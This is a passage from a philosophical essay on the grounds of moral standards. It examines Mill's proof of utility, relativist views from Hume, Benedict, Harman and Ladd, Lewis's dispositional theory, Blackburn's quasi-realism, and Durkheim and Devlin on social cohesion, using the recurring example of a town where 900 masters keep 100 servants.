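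This reply shows only that the two properties *could* be the same. Chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, because they could split it into two gases and make it again from them. A theorist who identifies goodness with shared concern needs comparable evidence, which modern naturalists have tried to provide for their own theories. A follower of Moore could also say that people who learn the chemistry stop wondering whether water is H₂O, whereas someone who knew everything about what people care about could still wonder whether those things were good. The naturalist might answer that we would stop wondering about this too if we understood ethics as well as we understand water.

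A theorist who says that shared concern *grounds* moral standards can avoid the dispute, because a ground doesn't have to be identical to what it grounds. A legislative vote makes a rule legally binding, but being legally binding isn't the same property as having won a vote. The theorist can agree with Moore that goodness is a separate property and still say that people's concerns determine which things have it.

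### Whether people want only happiness

The third step of Mill's argument looks false, since people seem to want many things besides happiness. Mill agreed that some people want virtue or money for its own sake. He said money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", but people come to associate it with the pleasures it buys. A miser ends up wanting the money more than anything he could spend it on. According to Mill, money has become part of the miser's happiness, and virtue can become part of a good person's happiness in the same way.

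But Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asked whether Mill really believed that the miser's coins were part of anyone's pleasant feelings. Miller suggests that what the miser wants for its own sake is the pleasure of knowing he has the money. This reading makes Mill consistent, but it means that nobody, strictly speaking, wants money or virtue for its own sake, which is not what Mill appears to say.

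Moore also thought that Mill had confused the cause of a desire with its object. In Moore's example, the thought of drinking a glass of port may already please him, and that pleasure may help produce his desire, but the desire is for the port. Even if he also expects pleasure from drinking it, pleasure cannot be all he wants, because a desire for pleasure alone would not lead him to port rather than some other drink.

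Sayre-McCord calls his own defence of Mill half-hearted because he doubts Mill's psychology. Rogers (2013), in *The Schadenfreude Objection to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's Defense of Mill's Principle of Utility*, quotes his suspicion that some people are committed to the value of happiness, others to the value of rational nature, as Kant thought everyone was, and plenty of others to something else. This is also a problem for theories that ground standards in shared concern. Even if everyone in the town cares about freedom, some may care more about honour or piety, and their shared concern for freedom doesn't determine what to do when these values conflict.

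### From each person's good to everyone's

F. H. Bradley said that Mill's second step left his followers with a choice between two arguments, which Sayre-McCord quotes. Both start from the premise that everybody desires his own pleasure. The first concludes that everybody desires his own pleasure, which is trivial. The second concludes that everybody desires everybody else's pleasure, which is plainly a bad argument. Sayre-McCord thinks Mill meant neither argument.

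Critics usually accuse Mill of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that a collection must have any property that all its members have. Miller replies that such inferences are sometimes reasonable. A bushel of spherical apples isn't spherical, but a pallet of heavy gold bars is heavy. In a letter to Henry Jones in 1868, Mill explained that since A's happiness is a good, B's is a good, and so on, "the sum of these goods must be a good". Sayre-McCord reads the letter as distinguishing between being good and being good *to* a particular person. A servant's freedom could be good, and good to the servant, without being good to a master who would lose the servant's labour.

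This explanation makes the addition seem harmless, but the problem now lies earlier in the argument. The first step shows at most that each person has evidence that their own happiness is good. Orsi notes that a desire gives this evidence only to the person who has it. If it also gave evidence to everyone else, Mill could have left out the separate step about the general happiness. In the letter, Mill starts from the claim that A's happiness is a good, and not merely a good to A, which a selfish person would dispute.

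The sum also ignores how happiness is distributed. Suppose the servitude raises the happiness of each of the 900 masters by 1 unit and lowers that of each of the 100 servants by 8. The masters gain 900 units and the servants lose 800, so the servitude raises the total. Utilitarians can reply that losing one's freedom is much worse than this. If each servant lost 10 units, the total would fall by 100. But if the first numbers were right, utilitarians would have to prefer the servitude unless some alternative did better. Mill also needs a premise that connects value with action. D. P. Dryer, in *Mill's Utilitarianism* (1969), identifies it as the claim that people should do something if and only if its consequences would be more desirable than those of any alternative, and says Mill takes this for granted.

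Rogers objects that some people enjoy the unhappiness of others. If happiness is good, and the causes of good things are good, then unhappiness is sometimes good. Rogers concludes that a defender of Mill must deny that the causes of good things are good, and so can't recommend any actions. This doesn't seem to follow, because something can be useful as a means and still bad in itself, like a painful injection. Mill can count a cruel master's pleasure as good and the servant's misery as bad, and compare them.

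Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, argues that the whole proof is valid if we read it in light of Mill's theory of practical reason. Millgram takes that theory to be instrumentalist, meaning that reasoning can find means to our existing ends but can't choose those ends. For an ultimate end, being desirable is then the same as being desired, so the first step of the proof only restates its premise. The second step relies on Mill's test for comparing pleasures, on which the better of two pleasures is the one that people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. Mill hoped that better institutions would eventually produce a majority who naturally want the general happiness. On Millgram's reading, their preference makes the general happiness desirable for everyone, including people who don't want it yet.

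Sayre-McCord objects that the proof would then succeed only if people ended up accepting its conclusion, which is no argument for accepting it. Miller replied to Millgram in *On Millgram on Mill* (2004) that Mill was not an instrumentalist. Millgram thinks the theory is incoherent, because it can't explain why experienced people's preferences should have this authority. The reading also replaces what everyone wants with what a future majority will prefer. If institutions instead produced a majority who had experienced both kinds of society and preferred one with servants, the same test would seem to favour servitude.

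### People who do not share the concern

Suppose that one of the 100 servants, Clara, does not care about being free. If the rule against servitude is correct only because *everyone* cares about their freedom, then Clara's indifference leaves the other 99 unprotected, which is absurd. The theorist could say that the rule protects only people who care, but then Clara's master may keep her, even if she is indifferent only because she grew up in servitude. Saying that it is enough for nearly everyone to care seems more sensible, but the theorist would have to explain how many people are needed and why their concern settles how others may treat Clara. The theorist could also appeal to what Clara would care about if she had known a different life, but then the rule would no longer rest on what people in fact care about.

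Clara is much less of a problem if desire is only evidence of value. She would be like someone who can't see red, whose eyesight is no reason to think that tomatoes are grey. On Sayre-McCord's reading, Mill can say that Clara has reason to value freedom even though she doesn't value it. But this answer relies on the value of freedom not depending on her desires, so someone who thinks that it does can't give the same answer.

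A master who cares only about his own freedom is a more serious problem. We could draw a table with a row for each of the 1,000 people in the town, a column for each person's freedom, and a tick wherever the person in the row cares about the freedom in the column. If everyone cares about their own freedom, we can tick the 1,000 cells on the diagonal, but we still don't know whether to tick any of the other 999,000. Everyone in the town may care about "freedom" even if there is no single person's freedom that they all care about.

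Sayre-McCord thinks that Mill and Kant both filled this gap with an assumption about how people value things. Someone may want to get a piece of cake because it looks good, or he may care only about *his* getting it. If the master values freedom in the first way, he already thinks that freedom is good, and he can't consistently say that a servant's freedom is worthless. He might still deny that he has to do anything about the servant's freedom. C. D. Broad suggested that someone could accept that other people's happiness is as valuable as his own and still hold that his only direct duty is to promote his own.

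But if the master values freedom only as his own, he isn't inconsistent. This kind of desire seems common, though Moore thought it was incoherent. A football fan can want his own team to win without thinking it would be equally good for the other team to win. The master can admit that freedom is good to the servant, just as the fan admits that a win would please the other side.

The master might respect the servants' freedom out of self-interest if they could threaten his. In a town where 900 people hold power over 100, the servants may not be able to. The theorist needs the premise that each person's freedom matters as much as anyone else's. Many people would accept this premise, but its correctness can't depend on everyone in the town caring about everyone's freedom equally, because the masters clearly don't.

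## Whether general approval can make an act right

Ben thinks the servitude is permissible because most of the town approves of it. Few philosophers have defended a view this simple. David Hume, the anthropologist Ruth Benedict and the philosopher Gilbert Harman come closest, though none of them quite shares Ben's view.

### Hume on the general opinion of mankind

Many of Hume's contemporaries thought people have to obey their government only because they have promised to, at least tacitly. Hume, in *Of the source of allegiance*, a section of his *Treatise*, argued that the duty rests on the benefits of government instead. He then appealed to popular opinion, saying that hardly anyone except a few philosophers traces the duty to a promise and that people's opinions on this subject are "in a great measure, infallible".

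Hume's reason was that we distinguish virtue from vice by the pleasure or pain we feel when we consider someone's character. Nobody can be unaware of their own pleasure or pain, so a character has just as much virtue or vice "as every one places in it". In *Of the measures of allegiance*, the next section of the *Treatise*, he left out the qualification and called the general opinion of mankind "perfectly infallible" in morals. He was defending the right to resist tyrants and pointed out that readers of history side with the people who took up arms against Nero.

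Although these remarks sound like Ben's theory out of context, Hume's argument is about each person's knowledge of their own feelings, and majorities have no special role in it. If 900 people feel pleased when they consider the servitude and 100 feel pained, the argument gives us no way to decide whose feelings count. In a footnote, Hume postponed the question of how a moral taste could be right or wrong. He said that people's sentiments are too uniform for the question to matter much, but they aren't uniform in Ben's town.

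The remark about tyrants may treat opinion as a sign rather than a ground. Hume thought everyone has an implicit notion that they owe obedience only for the sake of the public interest, even if few could explain this. Their opinion would then be a reliable sign of how obedience is connected with the public interest, which is closer to Anna's use of popularity than to Ben's.

The argument from feelings is closer to Ben's theory. It has the odd consequence that a successful campaign against rebels makes rebellion more vicious, if rebellion is as vicious as people think it is. Hume noticed that politicians encourage people to think worse of rebels than they otherwise would. He wrote that such efforts bestow "a farther morality on loyalty", so he may have accepted this consequence.

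### Benedict on approved habits

*Anthropology and the Abnormal* (Benedict, 1934) is mainly about mental illness. Benedict argued that people whom Americans would consider abnormal could be honoured elsewhere. The Shasta of California, for example, gave great authority to women who fell into trances. On the Melanesian island of Dobu, people were so afraid of poison that no woman left her cooking pot unattended, and they thought one man was crazy because he was cheerful and liked to help.

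Benedict concluded that culture determines what is normal within a very wide range, and she thought the same was true of ethics. She wrote that morality "is a convenient term for socially approved habits". People have always preferred to call something morally good rather than habitual, but she thought that historically the two meant the same. She compared the way a society acquires its ethics to the way a language acquires its sounds. People can make many sounds, but each language uses only some of them, and nobody consciously chose which.

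If societies acquired moral rules in this way, step 3 of the argument might well be true of those rules, since a different set of consonants would serve a language about as well. But one of Benedict's examples counts against the comparison. Custom on Dobu forbade sharing seed even within a family, and the whole society was close to starvation for months before each harvest. A rule that allowed sharing would presumably have served the Dobuans better.

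Benedict's examples also show more about what people find normal than about what they find right. The Dobuans laughed at the cheerful man, but people can laugh at someone without thinking he has acted wrongly. A habit can also be normal where most people disapprove of it, as tax evasion sometimes is. Ben therefore needs only the word "approved" from her phrase, not "habits".

### Harman on implicit agreement

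Gilbert Harman defended a more careful relativism in a 1975 article, translated into Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). He compared "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. Harman thought an act can likewise be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another.

People have an agreement in Harman's sense when each of them intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. They need not have discussed the principles. This is close to David Lewis's definition of a convention, and Harman deliberately set aside whatever distinguishes moral agreements from the rules of traffic and etiquette.

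Harman applied his theory only to what he called inner judgements, such as the judgement that someone ought not to have done something. These imply that the person had a reason not to do it, and Harman assumed that people's reasons come from their own goals, desires and intentions. He wrote such judgements as Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*), which means roughly that if an agent *A* has motivating attitudes *M*, then given considerations *C*, *D* is the course of action supported by the best reasons. He hypothesized that *M* consists of intentions to keep to an agreement.

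Harman imagined a contented hired killer who grew up respecting his criminal "family" and despising everyone else. The killer has orders to murder a bank manager, and our arguments against it would only make him laugh. Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that the killer *ought* not to do it. He thought we could still call the killer a criminal and say it is terrible that such people go around killing.

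Harman also thought it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He explained this by arguing that Hitler was beyond the reach of the moral considerations behind our judgement. The enormity of the crime might explain it just as well. Harman replied that we can comfortably say Stalin ought not to have killed millions, if we imagine that he did so in anguish because he expected something even worse otherwise. But whether Stalin acted wrongly in that imagined case is open to argument, and the remark about Hitler may sound weak only because it is so obvious.

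Harman's theory doesn't support Ben's verdict on the servitude. The 100 servants presumably obey because they have to, not because they intend to keep to an arrangement with their masters, so the only agreement that allows the servitude is one among the masters. The servitude may not be wrong relative to that agreement, but the 900 approvals don't make it permissible for the whole town. Harman also left open whether some moralities are objectively better than others, and his theory doesn't apply to judgements that an institution is unjust. A critic therefore can't refute him just by pointing out that the servitude is unjust.

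He suggested that people reach these agreements through implicit bargaining. This would explain why most of us think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. Rich and poor both gain from a rule against harm, but the rich gain less than the poor from a rule requiring people to help one another. By the same reasoning, masters with nothing to fear from their servants have little reason to agree to a rule that protects the servants.

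### Ladd's route from diversity to relativism

Benedict moved quickly from the variety of customs to a conclusion about morality. The philosopher John Ladd divided this reasoning into two claims. The diversity thesis is that moral principles differ from culture to culture, and the dependency thesis is that all morality is rooted in culture. Together they are supposed to show that no moral principle is valid for everyone. Lee (2004), in *Ladd's Argument*, points out that the conclusion follows only if we strengthen both claims:

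1. There is no moral principle that all societies accept.
2. A moral principle is valid for a society only if that society accepts it.
3. Therefore, no moral principle is valid for all societies.

Ordinary evidence of moral diversity doesn't establish the first premise. Suppose three towns all forbid murder, the first also forbids servitude, and the second also forbids lending at interest. Their codes differ, but they share a principle. Benedict herself thought it quite possible that all humans share some minimum of right and wrong. If they do, the first premise is false.

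The second premise is much stronger than the claim that morality is "rooted in culture". That claim could mean only that people learn morality from those around them, as they learn arithmetic. It could also mean that what people ought to do depends on local circumstances, such as whether builders are working near a fault line and need to brace the walls. Neither reading makes a principle's validity depend on whether anyone accepts it. The diversity of customs doesn't establish that dependence either, since some societies may be mistaken.

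Even the strengthened argument does not establish Ben's theory. Its second premise is that a principle is valid *only if* a society accepts it, so the principle might also have to meet some other condition, such as doing no serious harm. Ben needs the stronger claim that a principle is valid *if* most people accept it, and valid *because* they do. That claim would also make a principle valid everywhere if every society accepted it, so people could accept Ben's theory and still believe in a universal morality.

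Ladd's conclusion is about which principles bind people, while Harman's 1975 thesis is about what we mean when we say someone ought to do something. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman treats these as separate forms of relativism. Someone could accept his account of "ought" and still think the same agreement binds everyone.

### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can likewise ask whether the 900 people in the town approve of the servitude because it is permissible, or whether it is permissible because they approve of it.

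Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, distinguishes two uses of "because". It can introduce a ground, as in "Xanthippe is a widow because Socrates died", or somebody's reason, as in "He went to the store because there was a sale". When we ask whether an act is wrong because people disapprove of it, we are asking about a ground, but when we ask whether people disapprove of it because it is wrong, we are usually asking about their reasons.

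Ben can therefore say that hair-pulling is wrong because the town disapproves of it, and that the town disapproves of it because it hurts. But he can't say that everyone disapproves of it because it is wrong. On his theory, that would mean everyone disapproves of it because most people do. One person might disapprove out of respect for the majority, but somebody must have had a different reason first. This is awkward for Ben, because people often give an act's wrongness as their reason for disapproving of it.

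If people disapprove of hair-pulling because it hurts, it might seem simpler to say that the pain makes it wrong, whatever anyone thinks. Ben could answer by comparing morality to law. Legislators may vote for a speed limit because fast driving kills people, but fast driving isn't illegal until they vote. This is a reasonable reply, but while we easily accept that fast driving was once both dangerous and legal, it is much harder to accept that hair-pulling was cruel but permissible until enough people disapproved of it.

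Hume used a similar argument in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* against philosophers who thought we discover right and wrong by reason. He asked why incest is a crime in humans but innocent in animals. If the answer is that only humans have enough reason to discover its wickedness, he said, the wickedness must exist before they discover it. He likewise denied that immorality could originally consist in mistakes about right and wrong, since such mistakes presuppose a real right and wrong.

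Hume didn't think this argument counted against his own view, because he took approval to be a feeling. A judgement that an act is right has to be about something, whereas someone can simply feel pleased when they consider an act. If Ben takes approving of an act to mean *believing* that it is permissible, his theory is that an act is permissible when most people believe it is permissible, and we still don't know what they believe. He has to say instead that approval is a feeling or some other attitude that we can describe without mentioning permissibility. He then has to explain how it differs from the pleasure people take in a good dinner.

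### Mistaken societies and outnumbered reformers

People usually assume that they can be mistaken about whether something is wrong, and that when one person calls an act wrong and another calls it right, at least one of them is mistaken. *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) lists both assumptions among those that relativists seem to reject. Ben's theory allows individuals in the town to be mistaken, but not the majority.

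One reply is that the majority can be wrong about the facts. Suppose the masters approve of the servitude only because they believe that the servants would starve without it. If this is false, Ben could say that their approval doesn't count. He would then be grounding permissibility in what the town *would* approve of if it knew the facts, which is a different theory. Even on that theory, the servitude would be permissible if a majority knew all the facts and still approved.

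Ben could also appeal to conflicts among the town's views. The 900 approve of the servitude, but perhaps everyone in town also accepts the rule that nobody may take the product of another person's work without paying. If popular rules outrank popular verdicts about particular acts, the masters are wrong about the servitude by the town's own standards. But if the masters have always taken the rule to protect only free people, their views are consistent.

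Reformers create a similar difficulty. Suppose Elsa, one of the 100 servants, argues publicly that the servitude is wrong. On Ben's theory, her claim is false while 900 people approve of the servitude. It is still false after she has persuaded 399 masters, because 501 people still approve. When she persuades one more, the town splits evenly and the servitude is no longer permissible, although nothing about the servants' lives has changed.

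A reformer can start out wrong, as someone who campaigned to bring back duelling probably would. But Ben's view implies that Elsa is wrong *because* she is outnumbered, however good her arguments are. Ben might reply that she is really making a proposal, like someone who campaigns for a new law without claiming that it already exists. But Elsa says that the servitude is wrong now and was wrong before she was born, so Ben has to tell her that she has misunderstood her own cause.

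Relativists often reply that reformers appeal to standards their society already accepts. If the town accepts that nobody may profit from another person's misery, Elsa can show the masters that they are violating their own principles. Some real reformers have argued this way. But on this view, her claim is true only if the town happens to accept a suitable principle, and she would presumably have just as good a case if it didn't.

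Harman has an easier answer, because his relativism doesn't cover judgements that an institution is unjust. Elsa can call the servitude unjust, and she can try to get the masters to make a new agreement. Harman's view doesn't make her wrong by definition, but he hasn't explained what makes her right.

### Whose approval counts

Ben also has to decide which group's approval matters. Suppose the town, where the masters are in the majority, belongs to a province of 5,000 people, 3,500 of whom condemn the servitude. If both majorities count, the servitude is both permissible and impermissible. Choosing the town seems arbitrary, especially since the servants are a group too, and they all object.

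If the group is all of humanity, Ben is no longer a relativist. The group could also be a single person, but then each master is right by his own standard and the town's approval no longer matters. A group of any size in between needs a boundary, and people near a boundary tend to belong to more than one group.

Acts that affect members of another society are harder still to judge by general approval. Benedict described a Kwakiutl chief, on the Pacific coast of North America, who regarded a death in his family as an insult to be wiped out by another death. When his son died, he visited another man, announced, "My prince has died today, and you go with him", and killed him. The chief's society thought this noble. If only the approval of the killer's society counts, the killing was right even if the victim's people condemned it.

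Harman answers that each "ought" is relative to particular attitudes, so two of them can conflict without contradiction. In one of his examples, a friend discovers that someone is a spy, and the spy says, "As a citizen, you ought to turn me in, but I hope you don't." The friend may have one obligation as a citizen and another as a friend. This seems true to life, but it leaves open what the friend should do. Harman might say that the friend has to weigh the reasons he actually has, and that there is no further fact to discover. Ben can't say this, because he thought the town's approval settled the matter.

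### The counterfactual test

The third assumption on Streumer's list is that a wrong act would still have been wrong even if we had not thought so. Philosophers often use it to test theories like Ben's by asking whether torture would be right if everyone came to approve of it.

Asking whether torture would be right if everyone approved of it is fair only if nothing else changes. If people had also stopped feeling pain, torture might be harmless, and nearly every theory would allow it. So we have to imagine people who suffer under torture exactly as we do but approve of it. Ben's theory implies that torture would be right among them.

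Ben could accept this, as some people in Pölzler and Wright's survey apparently would. He could add that we recoil from the imagined society because we judge it by our own standards, the only ones we feel attached to. That would explain the intuition even if it were false. But most people are more confident that the torture would be wrong than they are of any theory of what wrongness is, so it is reasonable to count the test against his view.

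The test is less informative about more complicated theories, because whether an act *would* be wrong under other conditions is a different question from what *makes* it wrong. Berker gives an example from utilitarianism. Suppose an act is required exactly when it maximises happiness. Then if the act weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. It doesn't follow that it maximises happiness *because* it is required, since the explanation runs only from happiness to requirement.

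An act's rightness or wrongness can also have more than one sufficient ground. Suppose breaking a promise to a neighbour is wrong both because the town disapproves of it and because it harms the neighbour. If the town stopped disapproving, breaking the promise would still be wrong, so the town's disapproval could be a ground of its wrongness even though the act passes the test. This doesn't help Ben, who thinks approval is the only ground, but it might help someone who thinks approval is one ground among several.

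### What we would value under good conditions

A theorist could count only the attitudes that people would have if they understood what they were judging. David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) proposes a theory of this kind, on which values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine as fully as possible what having it would be like.

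Lewis's theory is about value rather than right and wrong acts, but we can construct a parallel theory on which an act is wrong if we would disapprove of it after fully imagining it. The 900 masters may approve of the servitude only because none of them has seriously imagined being a servant. If they would disapprove after doing so, they and their whole society are wrong now. Elsa can also be right before she has convinced anyone. Unlike a constructivist, this theorist doesn't have to ask what people would agree to, only how they would respond.

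Lewis also asked who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses what such theorists should say if we are not disposed to value the same things. Some of the masters might imagine the servants' lives vividly and enjoy the thought. If most of them did, Ben's problem about majorities would return, and if each person had their own values, we would again have groups of one.

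Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, questions whether Lewis's theory fits the ordinary concept of value. Lewis thought we never take seriously the idea that values might differ from what we are disposed to value, because "no such possibility exists". Svavarsdóttir answers that someone may care a lot about having a spotless house and still doubt that it has great value. Lewis had also asked for a detailed story in which something specific is valuable although we aren't disposed to value it, and Svavarsdóttir suggests that theology can supply one. For example, a believer might think that God's purposes make humility valuable even if humans would never warm to it. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis's theory fails as an analysis of our concept but might still be a good proposal for reforming it.

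There is also a "So what?" objection. Suppose an oracle told the masters that they would disapprove of the servitude under ideal conditions. They could shrug and say that they aren't in ideal conditions. Svavarsdóttir suggests a defender should reply that the point of asking about value is to work through the thoughts and feelings oneself, so the oracle would be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when we have just started a thriller. This may be true when people examine their own commitments, but it seems less apt for Elsa, who would be delighted if the oracle persuaded anyone.

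### Fixing the standard to our actual dispositions

The counterfactual test is a problem for Lewis's account too, because our dispositions could have been different. There could be people who approve of torture even after picturing every detail of it. If whatever people are disposed to approve of is right, torture would be right among them.

The usual repair is to add the word "actual". On this version, torture is wrong because we, as we *actually* are, are disposed to disapprove of it. When we consider the imagined people, we apply the standard set by our own dispositions, not theirs. So torture would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it.

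The table shows which verdicts would be true on each version. Under good conditions, our society disapproves of torture and the other society approves of it. On the local version, the dispositions of the society being judged determine whether torture there is wrong, while on the fixed version, the dispositions of the society making the judgement determine this.

| | Torture in our society | Torture in the other society |
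|---|---|---|
| Our society judges | Local: wrong. Fixed: wrong | Local: right. Fixed: wrong |
| The other society judges | Local: wrong. Fixed: right | Local: right. Fixed: right |

The top right cell is the counterfactual test, where holding the standard fixed changes the verdict from "right" to "wrong". The two versions give different verdicts only when one society judges another.

The fixed version also suits reformers better. After Elsa wins over the town, its people will apply their new standard to the past and say, correctly, that the servitude was always wrong. On Ben's original theory, they would have to say it was permissible until the 400th master changed his mind.

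But the other society can fix its own standard in the same way. The bottom right cell is still "right" on both versions, so that society's members speak truly when they say that torture is right. Streumer reports Mark Schroeder's observation that a similar view, based on the speaker's own attitudes, has this result. If I hadn't disapproved of stealing and had said that it is not wrong, I would have spoken truly. The bottom left cell is arguably worse, because the other society can also say truly that it would be right to torture people *here*.

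Lewis himself thought the repair made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. We might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, and we could then have said truly that they are values, using the word "value" as we do now.

A defender can reply that those people would mean something different by their words than we do. If "metre" had been the name of a longer distance, people would still have been the same height. Similarly, if people with other dispositions would truly call torture "right", this shows only that their word applies to torture, not that torture would be right. This reply is correct as far as it goes, but it makes our moral standard look a lot like the metre, which is clearly a convention. Another length would have served about as well, so a critic could say that the defender has conceded step 3.

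The comparison with the metre also overlooks the conflict in moral disagreement. If the two societies capture the same prisoner and argue about whether to torture him, they want incompatible things to happen to him, so they aren't talking past each other like people who use different units. Streumer has a version that allows for this, on which the truth of a moral judgement depends on the attitudes of whoever assesses it. We would call our own judgement true and theirs false, and they would do the opposite. The two sides would recognisably disagree, though neither could show that its own assessment was the one that mattered.

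### Blackburn's reading of the test

Simon Blackburn had a different way of passing the test. As an expressivist, he thought a sentence such as "Kicking dogs is wrong" expresses disapproval rather than describing anyone's attitudes. He was also a quasi-realist, which means he wanted to show that expressivists can say nearly everything realists say, including that kicking dogs would be wrong even if nobody disapproved of it.

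Blackburn took "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean the same as "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". He treated the second sentence as an ordinary moral claim. As Berker quotes him, "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing". Someone who sincerely says the sentence expresses a willingness to tolerate cruelty to dogs whenever people stop minding it. Blackburn found this attitude repugnant, so he rejected the claim.

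If Blackburn is right, the counterfactual test isn't a neutral way of finding out what morality depends on, because we answer it by making a moral judgment. When we ask whether torture would be right if everyone approved of it, what matters is what torture does to the victim, and the approval is as irrelevant as the day of the week. On this reading, Ben's answer that it would be right is a bad moral view rather than a mistake in metaethics.

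Critics usually answer that the question can also be about what morality is, rather than which acts to tolerate. Ben seems to mean it this way, because he may dislike the servitude himself and still think that the town's approval makes it permissible. Berker raises the more basic problem that Blackburn equates a claim about what makes an act wrong with a claim about what would be wrong under other conditions. The utilitarian example shows that these claims are different, so even if Blackburn can reject the second, he hasn't yet explained what it means to reject the first.

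Streumer argues that someone who identifies wrongness with disapproval can adapt Blackburn's reply. Suppose we disapprove of torture even in circumstances where we would not disapprove of it. Blackburn takes "Torture would still be wrong if we approved of it" to *express* this further disapproval. Someone who identifies wrongness with disapproval can take the same sentence to *report* it, and the report would be true. Ben could try this too, if his town disapproves of hair-pulling even in circumstances where it would approve of it. Streumer expects realists to complain that such theorists only imitate what realists say, but realists have the same complaint about Blackburn. If the reply works for Blackburn, it is hard to see why it shouldn't work for Ben, and then the counterfactual test would no longer distinguish Ben's theory from its rivals.

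Sharon Street raised another objection to quasi-realism in 2011. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) reports that she uses "normative realism" for the view that some normative truths are stance-independent. Realists have to explain how our attitudes came to match these truths. Natural selection influenced our attitudes by favouring those that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those were also the correct ones. Street argued that quasi-realists face the same problem if they mean what they say about independence, and that if they mean something weaker, they aren't saying what realists say.

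A quasi-realist can answer that we have to use some moral attitudes to assess any of them. We think cruelty is wrong, and we can see that evolution gave us a dislike of at least some cruelty, so in this respect it gave us the right attitude. Street regards this kind of answer as question-begging, since creatures who had evolved to admire cruelty could defend their attitudes in the same way. The quasi-realist may reply that those creatures would be mistaken. The rest of us would agree, but this reply doesn't explain why we were lucky enough to evolve the right attitude.

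If the town's approval makes acts permissible, as Ben holds, he needs no coincidence to explain why the town mostly approves of permissible acts. Natural selection could have given people any attitudes at all, and the majority would still be right. But his theory explains moral knowledge this easily only because it makes a majority's approval correct whatever the majority approves of, including torture.

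## Social cohesion as a ground for moral standards

Social cohesion is a more promising ground for moral standards than approval, because a majority can easily be wrong about what holds its society together, while Ben's theory doesn't allow it to be wrong about what is permissible. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the classic statement of the idea that morality rests on social cohesion. English lawyers and philosophers argued over a version of it in the 1950s and 1960s, when a government committee proposed legalising sex between men. Their debate was about the criminal law, but many of their arguments also apply to the question of what makes moral standards correct.

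### Durkheim on solidarity

In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), Durkheim argued that traditional societies hold together mainly because their members are alike. They share beliefs and feelings, which he called the collective conscience, and he called the bond between them mechanical solidarity. People in modern societies have less in common but do different jobs and so depend on one another, which he called organic solidarity. C. L. Ten writes in *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, on The Victorian Web, that Durkheim thought shared beliefs still played a part in modern societies, though a smaller one. Hawkins (1979) notes that some scholars think he later came to see them as the basis of unity in every society.

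*Emile Durkheim on morality and society* (2023) quotes Durkheim's conclusion that "Everything which is a source of solidarity is moral". He added that if social life disappeared, moral life would too. He may have meant only that societies *regard* whatever binds them as moral. But if he meant that binding people together makes a rule right, the servitude in the town of 1,000 could be right, since it gives the 900 masters a common interest. In the same passage, however, Durkheim also calls moral whatever forces people to take account of others, and the servitude mostly lets the masters disregard the servants.

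Durkheim explained crime in a similar way. A crime is an act that offends strong collective feelings. Thomas, in *Social solidarity and the enforcement of morality revisited*, quotes him as saying "it is a crime because we condemn it". Punishment exists less to deal with the criminal than to strengthen the shared feelings of everyone else. Durkheim inferred that no society can do without crime, because if people stopped committing the old crimes, society would have to find something else to condemn.

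### Devlin's case for enforcing morals

In 1957 the Wolfenden Committee recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime in Britain. It argued that some private immorality is "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, an English judge, favoured reform when the committee asked him for evidence, according to The New York Review of Books, but he came to think the committee's principle was mistaken. In *The Enforcement of Morals*, Devlin (1959) argues roughly as follows.

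1. A society can't exist without shared ideas about good and evil.
2. If its members stop sharing such ideas, it will disintegrate.
3. A society may use the law to protect whatever its existence depends on.
4. Any immoral act, even a private one, can damage the society by weakening its shared morality.
5. So a society may use the law against immorality, and no area of morality is off limits in principle.

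Devlin supported the first two premises by describing society as held together by "the invisible bonds of common thought". Monogamy became part of English life because the English were Christians, but he thought it was now built into the house they lived in and nobody could remove it without bringing the house down, so he thought non-Christians had to accept it too. He supported the third premise by comparing immorality with treason. A society may punish treason because it needs a government, and he thought it needed a common morality just as much.

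For the fourth premise, Devlin imagined a man who gets drunk at home every night. The man may harm only himself, but Devlin asked what would happen if half the population did the same. Ten points out that this example doesn't help Devlin, because if mass drunkenness weakens a society, it does so whether or not people disapprove of drinking. Widespread celibacy would also cause problems, even in a society that admired it.

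Devlin thought the law should tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allowed, respect privacy where possible, and be slow to act on new moral questions. In his view, lawmakers should identify a society's morality by asking what any twelve people drawn at random for a jury would agree on after discussion. He didn't think the law should punish a practice just because most people disliked it. Deep disgust was a good sign that a practice was reaching the limits of tolerance, but there also had to be a deliberate judgement that it was injurious to society.

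Monogamy could hold England together without being right for that reason. Devlin observed that people support monogamy because they think it good in itself. In the 1965 version of the lecture, which Burra (2018) reprints in *HUL 360*, he also denied that anyone could teach morality simply by saying that society needs it. If he was right, a rule may bind people together only while they believe in it for some other reason. A town where everyone accepted the cohesion theory might lose its cohesion sooner than one where nobody had heard of it. The theory could still be true, but its defenders would have a reason not to promote it.

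### Positive and critical morality

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Devlin's most influential critic, replied at length in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). Hart revived the nineteenth-century utilitarians' distinction between positive and critical morality. Positive morality is the morality that a social group actually accepts and shares. Critical morality consists of the general principles people use to criticise social institutions, including positive morality. In the town, positive morality permits the servitude, and Elsa, the servant who campaigns against it, appeals to critical morality.

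Hart used the distinction to clarify that whether a society may enforce its morality is itself a moral question, which the society's belief in enforcement can't settle. Some societies punished black and white people for associating with each other, and their positive morality supported the punishment, but that doesn't show that the societies were entitled to impose it.

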